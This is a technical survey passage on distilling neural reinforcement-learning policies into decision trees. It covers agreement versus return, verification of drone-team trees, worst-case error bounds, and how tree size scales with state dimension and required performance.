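A tree's agreement score can vary widely with the sample of states used to measure it. These states usually come from the teacher's own episodes. *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024) warns that a good agent's episodes cover only a narrow region of the possible states, sometimes too narrow to produce a working tree.

Some researchers keep only the difficult states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to reroute power in a simulated grid with 20 lines by choosing among 219 switching actions. They recorded states only when at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. On these states, a tree with 199 nodes chose the network's preferred action 78.3% of the time. If such states made up a tenth of all operation and the tree matched the network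 in all the others, it would agree with the network 97.8% of the time overall.

The tree also outperformed its teacher, although it disagreed with the network in more than a fifth of the test states. In 100 test episodes of up to three weeks each, it earned 23.3% more reward on average, a retained return of 123%. It kept the grid running to the end in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons, including that training had not fully converged, so the network still picked its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state.

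The tree is much less successful as a description of the network. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree's depended mainly on which elements were connected to which busbar. An engineer who read the tree to learn why the network acts would get the wrong reasons even where the actions match. The tree's higher reward also did not guarantee safe operation, since in one episode the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

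### Similar agreement, very different returns

StarCraft II, a strategy game, provides a sharp example of how little agreement can reveal about performance. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, copied a trained agent that commands eight marines against eight enemies. They argue that existing methods pursue reward at the expense of fidelity, and their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward when student and teacher differ. They used it with trees and with two other kinds of student:

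| Method and student | Agreement | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |

Agreement varies by less than three points, while the share of games won ranges from almost none to nearly four-fifths. The student with the highest agreement won fewer than a third as many games as the support vector machine. VIPER, which favours states where a mistake would do more harm, did worst. Liu and colleagues think it discards too many useful examples in a game full of rare situations. In an easier battle with three marines on each side, agreement and win rate did rise together. FIPE raised the tree's agreement to 89%, from 72% with DAgger and 66% with VIPER, and its win rate to 88%, from about 77% with either.

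Rules can also match an agent's recorded actions fairly well and then fail as soon as they are used to choose actions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turns sentences that explain an agent's behaviour, such as "I do this when the speed is low and the angle is high", into rules. The system builds these sentences from about 10,000 recorded steps of the agent's play. It replaces each number in a state with a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states, and keeps the levels that the common states in a group share. A language model is used only to translate the user's question into a database query. If several actions share a condition, the rules generally choose the one the agent took most often under it. If a state fits no condition, the rules use the nearest one. Together, the rules form a policy that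 can play the task.

On cart-pole, these rules agreed with the recorded actions 73% of the time, averaged over several settings, but collected only 17% of the highest return in the cart-pole experiments. With two actions to choose from, guessing would already match about half the time. Terra and colleagues attribute the low return to wrong actions in a few critical states, and note that the rules imitate old data with a limited vocabulary and are never trained on the task itself. Agreement was measured on the same recordings the rules were extracted from, so it doesn't test how the rules act in the states that follow a mistake.

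The rules did better on mountain car. With five levels per variable, they matched about 92% of recorded actions and drove the car out of the valley in some episodes. In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, the agent tilts each antenna up or down to improve the signal. Rules with two levels per variable agreed with the agent 70% of the time and kept 98% of its return, while rules with six levels agreed more often (80%) but kept less of the return (91%). The two-level rules would therefore be better for replacing the agent, and the six-level rules better for predicting its next tilt.

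### A team of drones

Few experiments check a tree's safety and then measure the same properties in the original network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for a simulated team of drones. In the main experiment, five drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell in one of four directions. It senses only its surroundings, but can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells. The team earns 10 points for each target and 100 more for capturing all three, and loses 1 point for each collision and 0.01 points per step.

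The teachers were neural networks that learned to move and to communicate at the same time, and Farooq and Iqbal give their success rate as 73.8%. For each drone, CART fitted a tree to 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 episodes, using hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. Agreement on 20,000 further pairs rose with the permitted depth:

| Depth | Agreement | Tests in each tree | Expected disagreements in 200 steps |
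|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not given | 17.6 |
| 12 | 95.4% | not given | 9.2 |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 | 3.4 |

Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 adds 0.4 points of agreement but more than doubles the tree's size. The gain is smaller than the 1.2-point spread between repetitions at depth 15, so it may be partly due to chance. Farooq and Iqbal chose depth 15 because checking the deeper trees took 71% longer. Even the smaller tree has about 1,800 leaves, far more than people have handled in reading tests, though short extracts from it may be readable.

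They then translated the trees into a probabilistic model of the drones' movements and gave it to PRISM, a program that calculates how likely such a model is to reach a given situation. They made each leaf in the model occasionally produce a random action, to allow for its disagreements with the network. For collisions, they used PRISM to check two drones at a time, estimating the others' behaviour from recorded episodes. Adding the risks of all ten pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision risk, provided the estimates for the pairs are right.

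The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Farooq and Iqbal next ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured six of the 18 properties directly. The gaps are in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error:

| Property | Requirement | Trees | Networks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 ± 0.09 |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 ± 0.26 |
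| Keeping a minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 ± 0.29 |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 ± 0.25 |
| Capturing all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 ± 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 ± 0.68 |

The three safety properties in the table also held in the networks, with gaps of at most 0.6 points between the networks and the trees. The other two safety properties, avoiding deadlock and staying in communication range, have no published measurements for the networks. All three gaps exceed their margins of error, so the differences are probably real. They are reassuring because the networks did better than the trees on every line of the table. The collision figures are close partly because collisions are rare, but the trees' estimated collision risk is 50% higher than the networks'.

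The capture figures warrant caution because of an inconsistency. With three targets and 200-step episodes, "at least three captured" and "all captured within 200 steps" appear to describe the same event, yet the trees passed the first requirement, which demands 70%, and failed the second with 43.8%. The networks' 48.2% is also hard to reconcile with their 73.8% success rate. The safety figures do not depend on these numbers.

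### Why 98% agreement guarantees almost nothing

Farooq and Iqbal also prove how far a network's risk can exceed its tree's. The argument starts like the one for behaviour cloning: if the two disagree in a share e of states and an episode has H steps, the chance of any disagreement during the episode is at most H × e. In the worst case, the first disagreement leads straight to disaster, so

risk of the network ≤ risk of the tree + H × e.

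For the drones, e is 0.021 and H is 200, so the bound on added risk is 4.2, or 420%. This is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The larger trees of depth 20 lower the bound to 3.4, which is still too high to be informative. The bound falls below 100% only when agreement exceeds 99.5%.

To keep the added risk below one percentage point, e has to be below 0.01 / 200, or 0.00005. That means agreement above 99.995%, or fewer than one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. The drone study's test set had 20,000 pairs, so a tree that just met the target would disagree with the agent about once on it. By the statistical rule of three, a tester would need about 60,000 independent states with no disagreements to be 95% confident that a tree meets the target.

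If one drone's tree agrees with its network on 97.9% of steps, and disagreements are independent from step to step, the tree would match the network for an entire 200-step episode only about 1.4% of the time (0.979²⁰⁰). The chance that all five drones' trees match throughout would be far smaller. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so more episodes may pass without one, but a tree with 97.9% agreement is still a poor guide to exactly what its network will do over 200 steps.

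The bound is loose for the drones, but some tasks come close to it. If a robot is walking along a narrow ledge where every wrong step is fatal, a copy that goes wrong independently in 2.1% of steps would fall in 98.6% of 200-step episodes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) cites a task with only three states in which errors compound as badly as the general bound for behaviour cloning allows. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as fairly mild when states and actions are discrete, but cites a proof that in continuous control no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth in errors.

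Foster and colleagues also found a way out of the horizon problem. Suppose the student belongs to a set of candidate policies that includes the teacher's own. If training penalises the student by the logarithm of the probability it gives to each of the teacher's actions, its expected loss after n recorded episodes is at most on the order of

R × log(number of candidates) / n,

where R is the range of possible returns. H does not appear. For a fixed number of episodes, a longer task supplies more decisions to learn from, and the error per decision can fall fast enough to compensate. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the episode.

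A small tree usually fails the condition. If it has too few leaves to reproduce the network's choices, some disagreement remains however many episodes are recorded, and longer episodes give it more chances to do harm. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related mismatch, in which the teacher reads a robot's exact state while the student has only recent camera images. Its upper bound on the student's loss adds a term for each step at which the images leave the state uncertain, and when the robot's movements are partly random, some of the error can be impossible to remove. Adding leaves reduces the mismatch for trees, so limiting a tree's size also limits how long an episode can be before the guarantee fails.

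### Where the disagreements fall

The measured safety gaps in the drone study were hundreds of times smaller than the bound allows. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the trees and networks disagreed. About 68% of disagreements occurred in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision. Drones coordinate their captures in crowded areas, which fits the larger gaps on properties that involve coordinated captures.

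The small share of disagreements that occurred near another drone (7%) explains only part of the difference. Counting only these reduces e from 2.1% to about 0.15%, which over 200 steps still allows an added collision risk of about 29 percentage points. The measured gap was 0.1, so most disagreements near another drone must also have been harmless, perhaps because the tree and the network chose different moves that were both safe.

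The 7% also doesn't show that the trees are especially accurate near other drones, because Farooq and Iqbal do not report how much time the drones spend that close together. If the drones spent 3% of their time that close, the trees would be wrong there more than twice as often as on average. The close match in safety might then come mostly from the drones keeping apart, and it could weaken if they started in a cluster. Farooq and Iqbal placed the drones at random and say that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results.

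Overall agreement is the wrong quantity to maximise when a tree will be used to check safety. A tree that agrees with the agent 95% of the time and errs only in open space could be a better basis for a collision check than one that agrees 99% of the time but errs when drones are about to meet. Measuring agreement in dangerous states requires enough examples of them, and a good agent rarely visits those states.

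### Removing the gap

One way to avoid the problem is to convert the network exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) transforms a network controller into an equivalent soft decision tree, so the two share every property. The tree's size grows at most polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer. This is a much better guarantee than exponential growth, but the tree still grows with the network and may soon be too large to read.

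Another approach is to make an approximate copy and prove how far off it can be. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states, along with a simplified policy that can run in both the model and the real task. They prove limits on how much the policy's return, or its chance of reaching a goal safely, can differ between the two, and estimate those limits from the states the policy visits. They note that earlier work on trees copied from neural networks offered no such guarantee. The method in a successor paper, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), produces the simplified policy up to ten times faster. Both methods' guarantees cover the simplified policy, so users must run that policy in place of the original to benefit from them.

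Bastani and colleagues also treated their Pong tree as the controller itself. After the solver found the losing position, they located the region where the tree chose a bad action and added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, and this proof does not depend on the tree agreeing with the network.

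## Dimension: what more state variables cost

The fear that extracted trees will become enormous as the state gains variables comes from how tables grow. The simplest reinforcement-learning agents use a table that stores one number for every action in every state. If d variables each take one of m values, there are m^d states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works this out for a robot whose six variables are its position and velocity in two directions, its battery level and its distance to an obstacle. With 20 levels per variable and five actions, the table needs 20⁶ × 5 = 320 million entries. With ten variables, it would need about 51 trillion.

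A tree can be far smaller than such a table because one leaf covers every state that passes the same tests. If the robot should recharge whenever its battery is less than a fifth full and drive on otherwise, two leaves cover all 64 million states. Adding a thermometer would multiply the number of states by 20, but the tree would stay the same as long as temperature doesn't affect the action.

State dimension therefore needs to be kept apart from the number of variables that affect the right action, and from the way those variables combine. Suppose a state consists of 21 yes-no variables. These are the smallest exact trees for four rules, using tests of one variable at a time:

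| The agent acts if ... | Variables that matter | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| the first variable is "yes" | 1 | 2 |
| any variable is "yes" | 21 | 22 |
| most variables are "yes" | 21 | 705,432 |
| an odd number of variables are "yes" | 21 | 2,097,152 |

For the "any" rule, the tree tests the variables in turn and stops at the first "yes". For the "odd" rule, changing any single variable changes the answer, so every path must test all 21 variables and the tree needs 2²¹ leaves. The majority rule also needs a large tree, even though it is simple to state.

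### The majority vote

Suppose a decision tree must determine whether most of n yes-no variables are yes, where n is odd and each test checks one variable. The smallest such tree has C(n + 1, m) leaves, where m = (n + 1)/2 is the smallest majority and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

The proof uses the narrowest wins, the states with exactly m yeses. There are C(n, m) of them, and each needs its own leaf. Suppose two of them, A and B, reached the same leaf, which must answer "majority". A and B have equally many yeses but are different states, so some variable is "yes" in A and "no" in B. The path to the leaf can't test that variable, since the test would have sent A and B different ways. Changing the variable to "no" in A therefore gives a state that still reaches the same leaf and gets the answer "majority", but it has only m − 1 yeses, so the tree is wrong.

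The same argument applies to the narrowest defeats, the states with exactly m noes. They need another C(n, m) leaves, all labeled "no majority". The tree therefore has at least 2 × C(n, m) leaves, which equals C(n + 1, m) when n is odd.

A simple tree has exactly this many leaves. It tests the variables in a fixed order and stops once either answer has come up m times. Filling in a leaf's untested variables with the losing answer gives a narrowest win or a narrowest defeat, and each of those comes from exactly one leaf, so the counts match.

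| Variables | Leaves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 11 | 924 |
| 21 | 705,432 |

Adding two variables multiplies the number of leaves by almost four but adds only two tests to the longest path, which has n tests. With 21 variables, a person working out one decision makes at most 21 comparisons, and 18.3 on average if all states are equally likely. That is tedious but possible, whereas nobody could read all 705,432 leaves.

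An oblique test removes the problem. It adds up the variables, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and checks whether the sum exceeds n/2. A tree with one such test and two leaves decides the vote for any n. A single unit in a neural network computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can represent a rule that takes an axis-aligned tree hundreds of thousands of leaves.

### Accepting some errors

An extracted tree seldom has to be exact, and tolerating errors can shrink it. A tree could poll only some of the 21 variables and report the majority among those. If all states are equally likely, the results are as follows:

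| Variables polled | Leaves | Agreement with the full vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 63.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 67.1% |
| 11 | 924 | 76.5% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% |

Testing 11 variables shrinks the tree by a factor of more than 700 but makes it wrong in nearly a quarter of states. A tree that stops early when one side is well ahead could do somewhat better, but close votes are common when each variable is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and deciding them takes many tests.

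For other rules, tolerating errors removes the dependence on dimension altogether. Blanc and colleagues prove a bound for their influence-based method in which the number of variables does not appear. Suppose some exact tree needs Δ tests on average over uniformly random states, and the copy may be wrong in a share ε of them. The method then builds a tree of size at most

2^O(Δ²/ε),

and Δ² improves to Δ^1.5 when the exact tree computes a monotone function. The rule "act if any variable is yes" needs just under two tests on average, whether there are 21 variables or 21,000, because half of all states end the search at the first test. The bound is therefore the same for both. For the majority vote, Δ is close to n, and the bound offers no such relief.

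Uneven inputs can shrink a tree even more than tolerating error does. If each of the 21 variables is independently "yes" nine times out of ten, a one-leaf tree that always answers "majority" is wrong in only about one state in 740,000. Trained agents also tend to encounter some kinds of state far more often than others, which is one reason small trees can agree with them so well. But if each variable records whether a sensor works, the one-leaf tree is wrong whenever most of the sensors have failed, and that rare state may be the one an inspector cares about.

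### One variable, thousands of leaves

Even a policy with only one state variable can need an enormous tree. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed such a task in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and the agent has two actions. Action 0 drops the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the H-th place, where H is roughly the number of future steps that still count towards the return. The agent earns a reward of about 1 whenever the first digit is 1.

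Ignoring carries, the agent can influence only one digit at each step, the one that moves into the H-th place. If that digit is 0, action 1 turns it into a 1, which earns a reward once it reaches the front. The optimal policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. As the state increases from 0 to 1, that digit alternates between 0 and 1, so the policy divides the line into 2^(H+1) intervals. Each leaf covers one unbroken stretch of the line, so for H = 10 the tree needs 2,048 leaves. Oblique tests don't help, because a weighted sum of one variable is just that variable rescaled.

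Accepting a slightly lower return does not help either. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the optimal return must have a number of intervals that grows exponentially with H. They also generated similar tasks at random and found that a fair share combined simple rules of motion with complicated optimal values. A short program that knows the rules of motion can still solve the task by looking ahead and picking the best action. Dong and colleagues show that each additional step of lookahead can double the number of intervals in the resulting policy, so a short calculation repeated many times can produce a policy that a tree needs many leaves to represent.

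According to a theorem in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the complexity of an optimal policy does not depend on state dimension if the task satisfies certain classical structural assumptions. This is compatible with trees growing as variables are added, because the theorem uses a different measure of complexity. It counts the regions in which the policy takes one action and records which regions border each other, but ignores their volume and the curvature of their boundaries. By that measure, the majority vote is about as simple as a policy can be, with two regions and one boundary for any number of variables. An axis-aligned tree has to build that slanted boundary out of small steps, which takes many leaves.

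### Finding the way through a maze

The most encouraging theorem about dimension concerns mazes. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent on a grid with d dimensions and k rectangular obstacles whose sides are parallel to the axes. Each move takes the agent one step along one axis and costs 1. A move into an obstacle leaves it where it is. They prove that some optimal policy fits in a tree of oblique tests with depth

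O(log k + 2^d).

In two dimensions the construction works as follows:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw one horizontal and one vertical line through the goal. With k obstacles there are at most 2k + 1 lines in each direction. They cut the maze into rectangles, each of which lies either wholly inside an obstacle or wholly outside all of them.
2. Treat the points where lines cross as the stops of a road network, and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to calculate the distance from each crossing to the goal.
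3. To choose an action, first find the agent's rectangle. A binary search compares the agent's horizontal position with the middle vertical line, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A second search does the same for the vertical position.
4. Compare the rectangle's four corners. For each, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal, and head for the corner with the smallest total.

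The construction works because some shortest route always passes through corners. Suppose a shortest route crosses its last vertical line before reaching the goal. From there the agent must go some distance up or down and some distance sideways, and the order doesn't change the route's length. If the agent first moves along the vertical line until it is level with the goal, it arrives at a crossing. The same argument applies to the part of the route before that crossing, and so on back to the start.

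The comparisons in step 4 are ordinary oblique tests. For example, suppose one corner at (0, 0) is 9 steps from the goal and another at (6, 4) is 5 steps from it. From a point (x, y) between them, the route through the first corner takes x + y + 9 steps and the route through the second takes (6 − x) + (4 − y) + 5. The first route is at least as short whenever x + y ≤ 3. Each leaf contains slightly more than a single action, since it holds a short instruction such as "move left until x = 0, then down until y = 0".

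With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Each binary search takes about eight tests and choosing among four corners takes three, so the agent needs about 19 tests. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two tests. The same tree remains optimal if the agent's moves fail at random with the same probability everywhere.

The theorem limits the tree's depth but gives no comparable limit on its total size. The 100 obstacles can produce about 40,000 rectangles. Each has its own set of comparisons with up to eight leaves, so the whole tree may have some 300,000 leaves. Mansour and colleagues call the tree small and interpretable because they measure complexity by depth. The tree makes it easy to follow one decision but not to read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues raise a related objection, asking how one can be sure that such a tree is interpretable just because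 it is a tree.

Higher dimensions also weaken the depth bound. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and the construction compares them one after another. That takes seven comparisons in three dimensions, 1,023 in ten and over a million in twenty. In the proof, finding the box takes on the order of d × log k tests. This matches the stated bound when d is fixed but can exceed it when d grows with k. The number of boxes also grows, to about 10²³ for 100 obstacles in ten dimensions.

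As in the earlier examples, the number of variables in use can matter more than the number in the state. If at most n coordinates of the starting point are nonzero, 2^n replaces 2^d in the bound. Mansour and colleagues prove no lower bound and leave open whether another construction could improve on the 2^d. Their theorem shows that some optimal policies in a few dimensions have shallow trees, but not that mazes in many dimensions require deep ones.

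### Tasks whose good policies have no short form

For some tasks, no good policy has a short description of any kind. Allender, Arora and colleagues proved this in 2002, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, for tasks that are easy to describe. In these tasks, the state consists of many yes-no variables, the next value of each depends on only a handful of the current ones, and the reward depends on a single variable. The full rules fit into a short table for each variable.

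The proof assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Nobody has proved the assumption, but most researchers believe it, and it is weaker than the common belief that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

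If the assumption holds, there is a family of tasks, one for each n, with the following property. For any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal reward. A decision tree with polynomially many nodes converts easily into a polynomial-size circuit, so the same limit applies to small trees, including oblique ones whose weights take few bits to write.

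The argument builds a task from an Arthur–Merlin game. Arthur has limited computing power and a coin to toss, while Merlin has unlimited power and tries to convince him that some statement is true. An earlier theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a game in which Merlin can convince Arthur of true statements but almost never of false ones. Allender and colleagues make Arthur the environment and Merlin the agent, whose two actions are sending a 0 and sending a 1. The agent earns a reward only if Arthur ends up convinced. If a small circuit could play Merlin well, one could solve the original problem by running it against a simulated Arthur many times and checking whether he is ever convinced. Every problem in PSPACE would then have small circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

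This result describes what happens as n grows for tasks designed to be hard, and it gives no figure for any particular task. It also has limited bearing on extraction. A trained network is itself a description of a policy, so if a network with a million weights plays a game well, a good policy for that game has a description of about that length. In the tasks of Allender and colleagues, no network of reasonable size could become a good teacher, so there would be no good policy to extract. Once there is a capable network, the open question is how much longer its policy becomes when rewritten as a tree.

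The gap can be very large in principle. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts that a network built from simple bent-line units divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear formula in each, and that deep networks can create exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Later work found that networks in practice stay far below this maximum, so the number of units is a poor guide to the size of the tree a real network would need. The exact conversion into a soft decision tree mentioned earlier avoids exponential growth, but each of its tests combines many variables. The majority vote shows that an exponential gap can remain for trees that test one variable at a time.

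Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, study another gap, between the complexity of a task's rules and that of its state values. In their introductory example, the state is a string of n binary digits, and the agent flips two digits of its choice at each step and earns a reward when all digits are 0. Flipping two digits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the goal only from states with an even number of ones. To tell whether a state has any value, one must therefore determine whether that number is even. By a known theorem, circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can't do this, although they can compute the task's rules and rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove the same separation for a much broader class of tasks.

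The result concerns the optimal action values (the Q function), and a simple policy can be optimal even when the value function is complicated. In the digit-flipping task, the agent plays optimally by flipping the first two ones it finds. If the number of ones is odd, no action achieves anything, so all actions are equally good. A tree that tests the digits in order until it has found two ones needs at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 leaves, or 211 for n = 20, while a tree that determines whether the state has any value would need 2²⁰ leaves, just over a million.

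Zhu and colleagues also trained small networks on data from five simulated robots and found that the networks approximated the Q function much less accurately than the rules of motion or the rewards. This fits their theory about values, but again doesn't show how complex the policy is. Other tasks do have complicated policies. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one in which deciding whether a given action is optimal is NP-complete, meaning as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

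### Node counts from four tasks

The theorems leave room for almost any relation between dimension and tree size, so the sizes of trees extracted from real teachers carry much of the weight. The figures that Bastani and colleagues reported in 2018 seem to show a steep rise:

| Task | State variables | Actions | Nodes | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 3 | 200 | 200 |
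| Toy Pong | 5 | 3 | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 or 8 | 3 | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 continuous torques | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

(Bastani and colleagues call their version of Atari Pong seven-dimensional but list eight variables.) From the first row to the last, the number of variables roughly quadruples and the number of nodes grows more than 3,000-fold. Fitting a curve to these four points would be a mistake, because the tasks also get harder and the actions more numerous as the variables increase, and the table doesn't separate these effects. For example, toy Pong has a wall in place of Atari Pong's opponent, and the half-cheetah has six joints to control at once.

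The required score also has a large effect on tree size. To play Atari Pong to an even score, a tree needed only 31 nodes, the same as for toy Pong. It needed 127 nodes to win by 20 points and 769 to win by the maximum of 21. The last point thus made the tree six times larger with no change in the number of variables. If Bastani and colleagues had required only 20 points, the tree would have grown by a factor of four from toy Pong to Atari Pong, instead of 25.

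The state dimension is also partly a matter of choice. In Atari Pong, the teacher received the screen image, while the tree received the seven or eight numbers in the table. Kohler and colleagues describe the same game with 20 variables. In *ReShap* (2026), the trees for two other Atari games test 16 features that a neural network extracted from the screen, so they have few inputs only because the network has already processed the image. The paper draws these trees only to depth three for readability, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. In each game, one teacher always chose the same action when it played without randomness, and its tree shrank to a single leaf because a constant policy needs no tests, however many pixels the screen has.

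### Forty thousand copies

The roughly 40,000 copies made by Kohler and colleagues cover 16 tasks, whose states have between 2 and 452 variables. To find out which attributes of a task best predict a copy's decision time and its size in bytes, they fitted a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and calculated how much each attribute contributed to its predictions:

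| Attribute of the task | Share of importance for decision time | Share of importance for size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | 80.9% | 35.5% |
| Length of the teacher's episodes | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Return of a random policy | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Return of the teacher | 1.5% | 16.8% |
| Return that counts as solving the task | 1.4% | 14.3% |
| Number of actions | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Teacher's return minus the solving return | 1.2% | 17.4% |

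Much of the first row's apparent evidence that dimension drives complexity may come from arithmetic. Some of the copies are linear policies, which multiply every state variable by a weight for every action. For Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 variables and 18 actions, that makes 3,240 multiplications per decision, however simple the best strategy might be. An ordinary balanced tree with 128 leaves makes seven comparisons in any task. Decision time therefore rises with dimension by construction in some kinds of copy but largely not in others, and the published figures combine them all.

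For size in bytes, dimension is still the most important attribute, but it accounts for little more than a third of the total importance. The three attributes that describe the teacher's return and the return needed to solve the task account for 48%. Kohler and colleagues also fixed the sizes of their students in advance, with at most 256 leaves for trees and two layers of 16 units for networks. A regression on such data can't show how large a tree the task would have required, because no tree was free to grow to that size. Importance scores also don't show the direction of an effect. All the copies come from only 16 tasks, so the evidence about task attributes rests on 16 cases.

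None of the copies solved Seaquest, which has 180 variables, while some relatively simple policies solved Pong with 20 and half-cheetah with 17. This is the clearest warning about high dimensions, but Seaquest also has 18 actions where Pong has six. Its copies came from a small number of runs with a fixed budget of 100,000 recorded states, which cover much less of Seaquest than of cart-pole. The failure shows that this procedure was not enough with these size limits. A larger tree or more data might have succeeded, but Kohler and colleagues tested neither.

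### The same limit for every task

Ringer and Tokic turned the question round by holding the limit at 1,024 leaves for every task. Looking only at tasks with continuous actions and positive returns removes one of the differences between cart-pole and the robots:

| Task | State variables | Continuous controls | Retained return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 100% |
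| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 90% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 46% |

Retained return falls sharply between 8 and 17 variables, but the number of controls also rises from two to six at that point, which alone could explain the drop. If a tree distinguishes only three levels of force for each control, two controls give nine combinations, and 1,024 leaves allow more than a hundred for each. Six controls give 729 combinations, which allows hardly more than one leaf for each, even before the tree divides up the states. The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues gives some support to Ringer and Tokic's suspicion about the leaf limit. It had nearly five times as many leaves and kept 96% of its teacher's return, although that teacher was less than half as good.

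The Walker2d tree walked well in some episodes and badly in others. It averaged 1,815 with a standard deviation of 1,061, while its teacher averaged 3,917 with a standard deviation of 401. Among the tasks with a few discrete actions, the trees for cart-pole, mountain car and Acrobot came close to their teachers, and the tree for the ordinary lunar lander scored 233 to its teacher's 149. A thousand leaves were therefore usually more than enough for tasks with eight variables or fewer. The study has only two tasks with more than eight variables, and both are runners with the same number of variables and controls.

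Farooq and Iqbal come closer to a controlled test, because they changed the number of drones and kept the rest of the task the same. With three drones, trees of depth 12 agreed with the networks 98.2% of the time. With five, the trees had to be 15 levels deep to reach a similar 97.9%. Three extra levels can give a tree up to eight times as many leaves, though Farooq and Iqbal don't report the size of the depth-12 trees. With seven drones and the same depth of 15, agreement was 96.8%. This 1.1-point drop is smaller than the spread between repetitions, which was 1.5 points for seven drones.

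Over the same range, the number of situations that the verification program had to consider rose about 70-fold, from 142,000 to 9.87 million. Tree size apparently did not follow this increase, possibly because each drone observes 14 variables regardless of team size, including a count of its neighbours instead of a list of their positions. The trees' features likewise cover counts, distances to the nearest drones and messages from at most four neighbours. Larger teams therefore made each drone's surroundings busier without adding variables to its tree.

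## Capability: whether better agents need larger rule sets

Whether better agents need larger rule sets depends on what "better" means. A tree that copies a fixed teacher may have to grow to earn a higher return, a stronger teacher on the same task may take a larger tree to copy, and an agent that learns to handle more tasks may need a larger rule set. Experiments have measured how size grows with the required return, but only in a few tasks. The evidence on stronger teachers comes from uncontrolled comparisons and indirect measurements. For additional tasks, much of the answer can be worked out by arithmetic.

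### A higher score from the same teacher

The clearest series comes from Atari Pong. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 to a single network that won every game by the maximum of 21 points. They then reported the smallest tree that reached each target score, once with VIPER and once with plain DAgger:

| Required score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an even game) | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
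| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

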